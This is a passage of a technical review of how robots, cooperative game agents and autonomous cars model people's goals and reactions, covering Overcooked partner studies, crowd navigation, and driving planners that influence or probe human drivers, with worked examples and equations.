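A robot can also keep the assumption that the person has the same goal and give up the assumption that they plan as far ahead. Dragan's example of the person who takes a mug by the most comfortable grip comes from a study that did this. A robot handed people an object that they then had to put somewhere, and the reward was the person's own comfort, both when taking the object and when putting it down. The robot's human model described the short-sighted choice of grip:

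$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t}\, r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The reward $r_R$ covers only the current step, whereas the robot maximizes $R_R$, the total over the whole task. The robot therefore looks for a way to hold the object so that the grip that is most comfortable now will also be comfortable later.

In an example with made-up comfort scores, a person has to put a mug on a shelf, which is awkward to do while holding it by the handle.

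| Robot holds the mug with | Person takes it by | Comfort at handover | Comfort at the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handle toward the person | the handle | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| handle toward the person | the body | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| handle away from the person | the handle | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| handle away from the person | the body | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A planner that assumes a shared goal aims for the highest total, 7, so it turns the handle toward the person and expects them to take the mug by the body. The person takes the handle instead, because 5 is more than 3, and the total is −1. Replanning doesn't help because the person is already holding the mug. A planner that expects a short-sighted person predicts a total of −1 if the handle faces the person and 6 if it faces away, so it turns the handle away. The person again does what is most comfortable at that moment, which now also works well at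 the shelf.

Dragan describes this as guiding people toward better plans than they would have made on their own. The robot doesn't need to know anything about the particular person, and it uses a very simple model of people in general. Dragan gives no figures for how much the participants gained. The approach also depends on people being short-sighted in the task. Someone who plans ahead would have taken the mug by the body anyway, and would have been slightly better off with the handle facing them (7 rather than 6).

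### Does a good partner need data from people?

Carroll and colleagues concluded that AI partners should learn from data about people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that a varied set of artificial partners is enough. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that the agents would develop different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. They saved a version of each agent before training, about halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to play with all the saved versions. The saved versions no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

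In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with different AI cooks. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, as part of a population, or with a behavior-cloned human model (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others.

Practice with partly trained partners was essential. Without it, soups delivered per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. The agent also did significantly worse with real people. Strouse and colleagues disagree with Carroll and colleagues about the need for human data, but their results support the criticism of assuming an optimal partner, because their agent did well by practicing with partners who were bad at the game.

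The comparison may slightly understate the value of human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the human model in training, so that model had less data than the one in the earlier study. They also acknowledge that their method needs a known reward and could produce poor partners if people have a different goal. All the artificial partners, good and bad, had trained to maximize the same score.

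Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In one of their kitchens, cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but a mixed soup earns nothing. Onion soup is the better choice because the tomatoes are far away, but some people go for tomatoes anyway. An agent whose training partners all maximized the score did not encounter this in training, so it drops an onion into the person's half-finished tomato soup and ruins it.

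Hidden-utility self-play gives some of the training partners a reward that differs from the game's score. This reward is a weighted sum, and different weights produce partners with different preferences. In example games with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the agent trained with this method and its partner scored 300 points. Three other agents, including one from Fictitious Co-Play, scored 0, 0 and 20 with the same kind of partner.

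Yu and colleagues also tested their agent with 60 volunteers, 12 per kitchen on average. When they asked people to score as high as possible, the agents did about equally well in the two simplest kitchens, and the new agent was significantly better in the most complex kitchen without tomatoes. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent put the wrong ingredient into a pot least often, and it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a started tomato soup. When people made onion soup, it did about as well as the others. Allowing for partners with other goals therefore lowered scores little or not at all when the person shared the agent's goal. The differences in score were modest in some kitchens, but the volunteers clearly preferred the new agent when they were free to play as they liked.

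Human data may still help. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) notes that some of the best reported results with human partners came from agents that used human data to keep their learned play close to people's. It also notes that recordings of people playing with each other don't show what happens when a person loses trust in an AI partner and starts to put in less effort or change strategy. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated play to generate many different partners, then adjusts it with a small amount of human data.

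### Practice in many kitchens

The rival explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely has since gained support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested whether its agent did well with people because it had learned human-like habits or because it had practiced in a wider range of situations, and found that both mattered. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separated the two explanations more cleanly. They trained ten agents by self-play and measured how much the score dropped when an agent played with one of the others. They then repeated the training but started each practice game from a situation that had come up when two different agents played together. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they saw more situations without seeing another agent's habits.

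Two of the five standard kitchens had hardly any drop to begin with. In the kitchen where a counter separates the cooks, the change cut the drop from 61 points to 8. In the two hardest kitchens, it cut the drop from 104 to 44 and from 118 to 71. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor results with new partners in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations. That seems a bit strong for the last kitchen, where more than half of the drop remained. Their partners were also other AI agents, and people are likely to have stranger habits.

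The explanation works less well when one cook knows something that the other doesn't. Gessler and colleagues built harder kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and has to communicate it to the other. Self-play agents invented private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a certain counter, that a new partner couldn't understand. In one of these kitchens, agents with the wider practice scored 161 with their usual partner and −55 with a new one. Driving can resemble these kitchens more than the original game, because a driver knows whether they intend to give way and the other driver has to work it out.

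Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They wrote a program that generates a very large number of solvable kitchens and trained an agent by self-play across them. Then they tested it with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens, neither of which it had seen before. People scored higher with this agent than with a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in the test kitchen (p < 0.001). Much of the reason earlier self-play agents cooperated poorly with people seems to be that each had trained in only one kitchen.

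However, the highest score went to E3T, an agent with a separate network for predicting its partner's actions. E3T had trained in the test kitchen with a partner that sometimes acted at random. People still rated the agent from Jha and colleagues as more adaptive and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gave way to people even when their strategy was poor, which made it pleasant to work with but lowered the score. A designer who measured only the team's reward would choose E3T, even though most participants would probably prefer the other agent.

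Other recent agents adapt to their partner during the game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested one with 119 people, and its teams scored significantly higher than teams with either of two strong alternatives. *CooT* (2025) compared another with three other agents, including one trained with hidden-utility self-play. It had the highest average score, and 18 of the 36 participants chose it as their favorite partner. Many said it got better at working with them as the game went on. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 people, the gains came from training with varied, suboptimal partners, much as in Fictitious Co-Play.

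In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with many partners in a wide range of kitchens. The partners were six agents that had each learned by self-play across generated kitchens, saved at early, middle and late stages of training. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's next move. When trained without this prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

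In a test with 73 people, the agent played in two kitchens that were new to it and scored significantly higher than five other agents, including those from Fictitious Co-Play and from Jha and colleagues. People also rated it the most adaptive. The five did not include E3T or any agent that had learned from human data, so the study doesn't show whether human data would have improved the result.

The agent from Zhang and colleagues predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had never trained with a person. It also roughly estimated its partner's skill, and its estimates for human partners loosely matched how much experience they said they had with the game. These estimates affected its actions. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion to start cooking, and the nearer pot on the right needs two. The agent tends to use the right pot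 if its AI partner is well trained, since it can rely on that partner to add the last onion, but tends to go to the upper pot and start that soup itself if the partner is less trained.

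## How does a car gain by modeling the other driver's own goal?

A planner that accurately models the other driver's goal can predict how that driver will react to each move it might make. It can then choose plans that work only because the driver reacts, such as merging into a gap that the driver will open once the car starts to move over. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle never considers such plans.

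### When no path looks safe

According to Dragan, treating other drivers as moving obstacles leads to cars that never get to merge onto a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. Such a car waits until nobody else's predicted path crosses its own, which may never happen in steady traffic.

Robots in crowds have the same trouble, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. If a planner extrapolates each person's movement, the area where that person might be grows with every step into the future, until these areas fill the room. Many engineers therefore tried to fix this by predicting each person's movement more precisely.

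Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, proves that precision isn't enough. Suppose the planner knows the exact path $\hat{u}_i$ of each of $n$ people in advance. Its cost $c$ is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions, and the best it can do is

$$J_n = \min_{u_R}\; c(u_R, \hat{u}_1, \dots, \hat{u}_n).$$

The people's paths are fixed, so each additional person leaves the robot less space. In a room of fixed size, $J_n$ therefore grows without limit as the crowd grows. Uncertainty about the paths makes this worse, because the planner also has to avoid places where someone might be.

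The proof doesn't apply to people who make room. In Trautman's example, a group walks shoulder to shoulder toward the robot. They would let it through, but the planner treats them as a solid barrier and sends the robot around them. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. A highway merge can fail for the same reason. If every gap in the next lane is 15 meters long and the car needs 25, a planner with perfect forecasts correctly finds that no gap is big enough, but it doesn't account for the fact that a driver might open one.

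Trautman's solution treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's paths together, giving a low probability to combinations in which two paths come too close. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination. This is much like a joint plan, except that the robot can stop expecting cooperation when the evidence is against it. If a person keeps walking straight at it, the robot changes its prediction and goes around.

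Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a dining hall at Caltech during peak hours. With nearly one person per square meter, the best planner did about as well as people who steered the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This suggests that trying to keep clear of people isn't always safe, because a robot that finds no good path may swerve unpredictably. But unlike people walking past a slow robot, drivers at highway speed may not have time to sort out a misunderstanding.

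### Planning through the driver's response

Sadigh and colleagues applied the best-response model to this problem. Their planner must compute the human's best response $u_H^*(u_R)$ to score any plan $u_R$. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the planner can't try every option. It starts with a rough plan and improves it by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the reward fastest.

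The derivation is in Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. A small change in the robot's plan affects its reward in two ways:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term is the direct effect. The second is the influence, which is how much the human's response shifts multiplied by how much that shift affects the robot's objective. If the planner treats the human as a moving obstacle, the second term is zero.

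The hard part is $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, because there is no formula for the human's best response. However, at the best response, no small change in the human's own actions can raise the human's reward, so

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial u_H}\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big) = 0.$$

This has to stay true when $u_R$ changes, because the human then moves to a new best response. Differentiating both sides with respect to $u_R$ gives

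$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R} = 0,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

The planner can calculate every term on the right-hand side from the human's reward function. The term in brackets measures how sharply the human's reward falls when they move away from their best response. The other term measures how much the robot's action changes what is best for the human.

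A made-up case with one number per driver illustrates the formula. Let $r$ be how far the robot car moves toward the lane line and $h$ how much the human slows down. Suppose the human's reward is $-h^2 - k(r-h)^2$, so that the human dislikes braking but also dislikes braking too little for the robot car's move. Here $k$ measures how much the human cares about keeping their distance. By the formula, the human slows by $k/(1+k)$ for each unit the robot car moves over, which is 0.75 for a careful driver with $k = 3$ and 0.25 for a hurried one with $k = 1/3$. If the robot gains 2 for each unit the human slows and loses 1 for each unit it moves over, its gradient is $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$ with the careful driver, so it moves further over. With the hurried driver, the gradient is $2 \times 0.25 - 1 = -0.5$, so it moves back. A moving-obstacle planner leaves out the human's response, so its gradient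 is $-1$ with both drivers and the car stays in its lane.

At each time step, the planner takes the current positions of both cars and a candidate plan, finds the human's best response to that plan, and uses the gradient to improve it. The planner repeats this until the plan stops improving. Sadigh used a standard optimization method that estimates how the gradient changes, which made planning nearly fast enough for real time.

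The search is local, so it finds the best plan near its starting guess and may miss a better one in which the cars pass in the opposite order. The derivative also describes a response that changes gradually, but a driver deciding whether to let someone in may hold speed up to a point and then give way all at once.

### Fitting the driver's reward

All of this depends on knowing $R_H$. Sadigh assumes that the driver's reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, $r_H = w \cdot \phi$, and chooses five features by hand: distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The closeness feature covers a region stretched along the other car's direction of travel, because being just in front of a moving car is more dangerous than being beside it.

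Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights $w$ that make the recorded driving most probable under the noisily rational rule.

With only two options, this is easy to do by hand. Suppose that easing off, compared with holding speed, gains one unit of distance and gives up one unit of speed. If a driver eases off in nine of ten encounters, the best-fitting distance weight exceeds the speed weight by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If the driver eases off in only one of five, the speed weight is larger by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Encounters of this kind determine only the difference between the two weights, so the method also needs recordings of other situations.

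Sadigh's recordings came from one person, who drove in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. The planner used the weights fitted to that person for every driver it met. Because the cars never reacted to the person, the recordings couldn't show how someone drives toward a car that they might be able to influence. Sadigh notes that the fitted model was good enough for the planner to affect people in the intended way, which is a lower standard than predicting them accurately.

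### Merging ahead, blocking lanes and backing up

When the car's only objective was to reach its own goal sooner, it merged ahead of the human. Sadigh and colleagues note that its plan anticipated the human's braking. To test how far such influence could go, they also gave the car rewards for particular human reactions. Ten people, all with at least two years of driving experience, then drove against it in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above.

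| Situation | Extra reward for the car | What the car did | What the participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, neighboring lanes | the human drives slowly | merged in front of the human | drove more slowly (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Highway, human behind the car | the human is further left, or further right | occupied two lanes | moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
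| Intersection | the human crosses first | backed up slightly | crossed first more often (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

The planner's model gives the human a higher reward for crossing when the robot car is further away, so the car reverses a little to make the human go. Nobody programmed it to back up as a signal. In all three situations, the participants responded in the intended direction but didn't match the model perfectly. When the car merged in front of them, for example, they slowed down on average, but their speed curve differed from that of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

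Dragan describes the baseline car in this study as one that treats people as obstacles, but in Sadigh's fuller account the two cars differed in their rewards. The baseline was rewarded only for things like speed and avoiding collisions, while the other car had an extra reward for affecting people. The study is therefore good evidence that a car can change what people do when it is rewarded for it, but much weaker evidence that a car without that extra reward would reach its destination faster by modeling the driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* tests efficiency more directly, and reports that a car planning with the fitted driver model was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

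Some of the three reactions are easier to predict than others. Nearly anyone brakes when a car pulls in just ahead, whatever their goals, so a simple rule about following distance might have predicted that reaction equally well. The intersection is more interesting because the car had to find an unusual action that would change the human's choice. But only ten people took part, and they drove in a simple simulator with no risk of a real crash.

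### Edging toward the gap

The merging example from earlier can include influence with one more option. Dropping behind is still worth 6, merging is worth 10, and a wait subtracts 2 and has a 0.2 chance of ending with a gap. The car can now also edge toward the lane line. This subtracts 3 in total, 1 more than waiting, but a driver who notices and reacts opens a gap with probability 0.9. If the car edges over once and drops behind when that fails, it earns on average

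$$0.9 \times (10 - 3) + 0.1 \times (6 - 3) = 6.6.$$

That beats the 6 for dropping behind at once. Allowing a second attempt raises the average only slightly, to 6.66.

If the driver doesn't react and the probability stays at 0.2, the same single attempt earns

$$0.2 \times (10 - 3) + 0.8 \times (6 - 3) = 3.8.$$

A planner has a reason to take the new option, edging over, only if it predicts that the driver will react. A moving-obstacle planner with an accurate forecast of 0.2 expects 3.8 from edging over, because its model assumes that the car can't affect what the driver does. It drops behind instead and earns 6. The shared-goal planner doesn't edge over either. It is certain that a gap will open anyway, so it values waiting at 8 and edging over at 7. It waits three times and earns 0 on average.

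Edging is also a waste if the driver would have opened a gap with probability 0.9 without it. The car would then earn 7.77 by waiting, as before. The gain from modeling influence comes from drivers who will make room only if the car edges. Whether a particular driver is one of them depends on their reward, so the planner needs to model the driver's goals as well as the fact that drivers react.

With a possible gain of 0.6 and a possible loss of 2.2, the planner should edge over only if it estimates at least a 79 percent chance that the driver will react. If the estimate is lower, it could drop behind or first look for a low-risk way to test the driver, as the car in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* sometimes does by inching forward. A planner that uses one fixed set of weights for everybody doesn't make this calculation, because it treats the reaction as known.

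### A driver who plans ahead too

The best-response model assumes that the human knows the robot's plan and accepts it. Sadigh starts from a weaker assumption, that the human guesses the plan from what the robot car has just done, but then simplifies by assuming the guess is exactly right. The justification is that the robot plans only a short way ahead, so the human can extrapolate. That is believable for half a second, but much less so for a whole merge, where the car's later moves depend on things that haven't happened yet.

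The second half of the assumption, that the human accepts the plan, can fail even with a patient driver. In the first table of rewards, the model predicts that the patient driver eases off for a merging car, which is worth 6 to them. But if this driver expects the robot car to give up when they don't make room, holding speed is worth 8 to them, so they hold speed. The robot car then gets at most 4 instead of the planned 10, or −20 if neither car gives way in time. Replanning repeats this mistake, as it does for a shared-goal planner.

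Sadigh acknowledges that the model would not work well in adversarial situations but defends it for everyday driving. Trautman had already warned that a related model for crowds would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. That model assumes that the robot controls the crowd, so people always give way to whatever path it picks. The best-response model is less extreme because a hurried driver in it may well refuse to give way, but the robot still always moves first.

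Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), including Sadigh and Dragan, develop this criticism in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* and offer an alternative. They argue that the best-response model only reverses the roles in the moving-obstacle assumption, since the human now plans around a fixed robot path instead of the car planning around a fixed human path. In their model, the car and the human can react to each other throughout the encounter.

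### Looking five seconds ahead

Fisac and colleagues split the work between two planners. The strategic planner plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps. It leaves out most of the physics and tracks only the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and their positions across the lanes. The simpler of two versions assumes the human stays in the left lane, which leaves about 74,000 possible situations, few enough to solve the game in advance.

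The calculation starts at the last step and works backward. In a situation $s$ at step $k$, let $Q_H^k$ be the human's expected total reward from there on, and let $a_R$ and $a_H$ be the two drivers' actions. Then

$$Q_H^k(s, a_R, a_H) = r_H(s, a_R, a_H) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_H^{k+1}(s', \pi_R(s'), a_H')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $a_H'$ is the human's next action and $\pi_R(s')$ is what the robot car will do once it gets there. The human chooses $a_H$ by the noisily rational rule, with probability proportional to $\exp Q_H^k$. The robot's expected reward follows from those probabilities:

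$$Q_R^k(s, a_R) = \mathbb{E}_{a_H}\Big[r_R(s, a_R, a_H) + \max_{a_R'} Q_R^{k+1}(s', a_R')\Big]$$

The important term in the human's reward is $\pi_R(s')$, which means that the human considers how the robot car will react. The model now includes the patient driver who holds speed to make the car give up. The human also only needs to see the robot car's current action, not a plan for the next five seconds. The robot keeps a smaller first-mover advantage because it still moves first within each half-second step.

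The tactical planner does the actual steering. It uses realistic physics but looks only half a second ahead, in five steps, and adds the strategic planner's estimate $V$ of how well things will go after that:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{M} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + V(x^M)$$

The car can look up the values of $V$ in a table while driving. It can therefore choose a move that loses a little reward now, such as pulling into the slower lane, because that move leads to a position from which it can pass.

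Fisac and colleagues compared this car with one that had only the tactical planner, on a simulated two-lane highway with one simulated human driver. The human's and the robot's objectives both favored the left lane, and the robot's also favored going slightly faster than the human and being in front.

| Maneuver | Tactical planner alone | With the strategic planner |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, starting ahead of the human | merges slowly | merges quickly |
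| Merge, starting behind the human | passes but never merges | passes and merges in front |
| Overtake, starting in the same lane | speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | passes and returns to the lane |

In the overtaking test, the robot car first drove up close behind the human when it used the more detailed version of the strategic planner, which predicted that the human would move over. If the human didn't, the robot car changed lanes itself. Fisac and colleagues call the first move tailgating. It pressures the human for the robot car's benefit, and the reward didn't discourage it enough.

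Fisac and colleagues tested whether the car did better because of its model of the human or just because it looked further ahead. They extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and gave it several starting guesses, which made it too slow for real use, but the car still failed to overtake. This doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since two seconds is much shorter than the strategic planner's five, and a longer horizon took too much computation. The human in this test knew the robot car's plan, as the best-response model assumes, so ignorance of the plan can't explain the failure.

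In a second test, the human drove at a constant 24 meters per second and ignored the robot car. The extended planner came up from behind, braked abruptly to avoid a crash and stayed behind the human, predicting at every time step that the human was about to accelerate as hard as possible. The shared-goal planner in the merging example makes the same kind of error when it keeps waiting for a gap. Modeling the human as having their own reward doesn't prevent this error if the planner assigns too much certainty to its prediction of how the human will respond.

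In their main tests, Fisac and colleagues left out the influence term from Sadigh's gradient. The tactical planner computed the human's response to its current plan, held that response fixed while it improved the plan, and then computed the response again. When the researchers added the term, both versions of the car tried to merge before they had finished passing the human, and crashed. In some other situations the term made no difference. It also takes much longer to compute, and the researchers recommend leaving it out of the tactical planner for these maneuvers. The strategic planner then accounts for the car's influence on the human, which lets the human react at each step and doesn't assume they can foresee the car's path.

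The car's behavior also depended on the planner's confidence in its human model. The car overtook the human when the coefficient $\beta$ in the noisily rational rule was 1, but stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3 because the simulated human seemed too unpredictable. A designer can therefore make the car more careful by lowering $\beta$, without removing influence from the model.

Every human driver in these tests was a program, and all except the one driving at constant speed maximized a reward much like the one in the planner's model. Success meant getting in front of the human, and the paper describes individual maneuvers instead of averages over many encounters. It makes a good case that the long-range game can produce plans the short-range planner misses. These simulations can't show whether real drivers would respond as the strategic planner predicts.

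Both methods handle one human driver at a time. The computation needed to solve the strategic game grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and Sadigh adds that it isn't clear how to set up the problem when several drivers are reacting to one another. One shortcut is to play a separate game with each nearby car, but that can make the autonomous car wait or yield unnecessarily. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead have the autonomous car work out which road users really affect one another and include only a few of them in its game. In simulated intersection crossings, this took much less computation than a game with everybody and avoided some of the unnecessary waiting.

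## How can the car find out which kind of driver it faces?

A car can learn about a driver by watching how they react to it. It can often learn faster by making small moves that different kinds of drivers react to differently. This information is useful only if the car gets it while it can still change its plan.

### Why an average driver isn't enough

A planner could fit one reward to many drivers and use it for everybody. In the earlier example, a careful driver slows by 0.75 for each unit the robot car moves over, and a hurried one slows by 0.25. The average driver slows by 0.5, so the robot car's gradient is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The planner would therefore not move the car either way, although it would with either real driver.

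According to MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, an article about a 2019 study, self-driving cars at the time assumed that all humans act the same way, which made the cars quite cautious at four-way stops.

A merge can also have several equilibria, and the other driver may have a different one in mind from the planner's. *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by treating each driver's intention as a private type in a Bayesian game, where each driver does as well as possible on average over the others' possible intentions. The planner updates the probabilities of these intentions as the cars move. The method assumes that all drivers hold the same beliefs about one another's intentions, which is a strong assumption for strangers on a highway.

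### What a look is worth

Suppose 30 percent of drivers yield, a yielding driver opens a gap with probability 0.9 per wait, and a non-yielding driver does so with probability 0.2. The average chance of a gap is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$. As before, waiting once and then dropping behind if no gap has opened earns $4 + 4p$ on average, which is now 5.64. Dropping behind at once earns 6, so the car does that with every driver, including the yielding ones, with whom it could have earned 7.77.

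Now suppose the car sees the driver slow a little before it has to decide. Yielding drivers do this with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this driver yields rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.6.$$

The average chance of a gap is now 0.62 and waiting is worth 6.48, so the car waits. The decision changes once the probability of a yielding driver passes about 43 percent.

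If the driver doesn't slow, that probability falls to 14 percent and the car drops behind, as it would have without looking. Looking therefore helps only in the 35 percent of encounters in which the driver slows, where it gains the car 0.48. A free look is thus worth $0.35 \times 0.48 = 0.168$ on average. Knowing the driver's type for certain would be worth about 0.53, so one uncertain sign gives about a third of that benefit.

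### Moves that make drivers show their type

The car may learn more if it acts before observing the driver. Suppose a slight move toward the lane line makes 95 percent of yielding drivers slow down but only 10 percent of the others. Observing whether the driver slows is then worth 0.372, more than twice its value without the move. The move is worth making if the car loses less than about 0.2 by making it.

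Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a planner a reason to look for such moves by adding an information term to its reward:

$$r_R = H(b^t) - H(b^{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_{\theta_H} b(\theta_H) \log b(\theta_H)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the planner's belief about the driver's type, which is highest when all types are equally probable and zero when one type is certain. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the car's ordinary goal, such as avoiding collisions, relative to learning about the driver. For each candidate plan, the planner predicts how each type of driver would respond, computes the updated belief after each response, and averages the resulting entropy over the types. Plans score well when the types respond differently.

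The information term rewards reducing uncertainty even when this can't change the car's decision. In the merging example, a look reduces entropy by 0.16 bits on average. If only 10 percent of drivers yielded, it would still reduce entropy by 0.07 bits, but a driver who slowed would have just a 28 percent chance of being one who yields. The car would drop behind the other driver whatever it saw, so any effort spent on the look would be wasted. The term can also fail to reward an observation that does change the decision. In the original example, seeing the driver slow raises the planner's estimate that the driver will yield from 30 to 60 percent, which changes its decision but leaves it less certain than before.

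*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts this explicit approach with an implicit one, which has no information term and builds future belief updates into the plan. The calculation that gave the look a value of 0.168 is a small example of the implicit approach. Under this approach, information has value only if it improves decisions, but the planner has to work out what it would do after each possible observation, and the number of cases grows quickly with the planning horizon.

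Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on two types of driver, attentive and distracted. They fitted a reward to recorded driving, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent distraction. The probing car nudged into the human's lane, braked in front of the human or inched into an intersection. The comparison car updated its belief in the same way but planned only to avoid collisions, so it kept to its lane, drove on or stayed put.

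Eight people drove against both cars in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" when they were attentive and a lower one when they were distracted (p < 0.0001 for both comparisons). It also backed off from distracted drivers, for example by returning to its own lane. The reported average probabilities, 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, combine the two cars, so they don't show how much the probing added. It is also easier to tell a driver playing a phone game from an attentive one than to tell a patient driver from a slightly hurried one.

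The study didn't test whether people mind a car that probes them. Sadigh and colleagues note that probing might turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a longer account, reports that probing improved the car's efficiency as well as its estimates.

A car that only watches can also misjudge the driver. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a human who would like to drive at 25 meters per second but is behind a robot car doing 20. A robot car that only watched estimated the human's preferred speed at 19.86 after 50 seconds, because the human had no chance to go faster. A car that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing estimated it at 23.56.

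### Probing within a safety limit

Recent planners are designed to limit the danger of probing. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that tracks the probabilities of three broad intentions (aggressive, neutral and cooperative) and of different ways of carrying each one out, such as braking gently or suddenly. It looks for moves that reduce its uncertainty, but rejects those whose worst simulated outcomes score too badly on average.

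In 500 simulated merges, this planner succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 to 92 percent for three other planners. It merged in 2.0 seconds on average, while the others took between 4.7 and 6.8. It failed in situations such as dense, very fast traffic, where the car had little room to probe and sometimes crashed after misjudging an aggressive driver. Probing may therefore help least in this kind of traffic, even though mistakes there are the most dangerous.

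A probe can also signal the car's own intentions. At a simulated intersection where two cars arrived together, the human took the robot car's small movements as a commitment to go first, and yielded. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) applies this to lane changes, with a planner that tries to learn the other driver's preference while communicating its own car's intentions. This signaling complicates the estimate, because a driver who yields to a probe might not have yielded without it.

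In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang and colleagues deal with the question of when to stop. If $v$ is the variance of the planner's estimate of the driver's type, they define clarity as

$$c = \frac{1}{1+v}.$$

The planner's objective includes a penalty proportional to $1 - c$, and the planner keeps an extra safety margin proportional to $v$. Both shrink as the estimate improves, so the car gradually stops probing and drives closer to the other car without a separate rule for when to switch. Wang and colleagues also prove that, apart from errors in solving the problem, probing can't add more to the planned driving cost than the current penalty, because that penalty is the most the planner could save by learning more.

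They removed parts of the planner to see what each contributed, using 2,880 simulated merges and intersection crossings.

| Version of the planner | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Allows for risk with a fixed margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

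The version that treated its best estimate as certain was the fastest but crashed most often. The planner therefore has to account for how uncertain its estimate of the driver's type is, as well as making the estimate.

In a separate comparison, the full planner succeeded in 94.6 percent of 500 merges, against 85.6 percent for a planner that didn't estimate the driver's type. The next-best planner, which also learned about the driver, succeeded in 92.6 percent and was about half a second faster. The ten-merge difference between those two planners could easily be due to chance. All the drivers in these tests from 2026 were computer programs.

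### When no type on the list fits

A planner that classifies drivers as attentive or distracted, or as yielding or non-yielding, can only identify types that its engineers thought of. It may have no type for a driver who is swerving around debris that the car can't see, or one who is looking for a house number.

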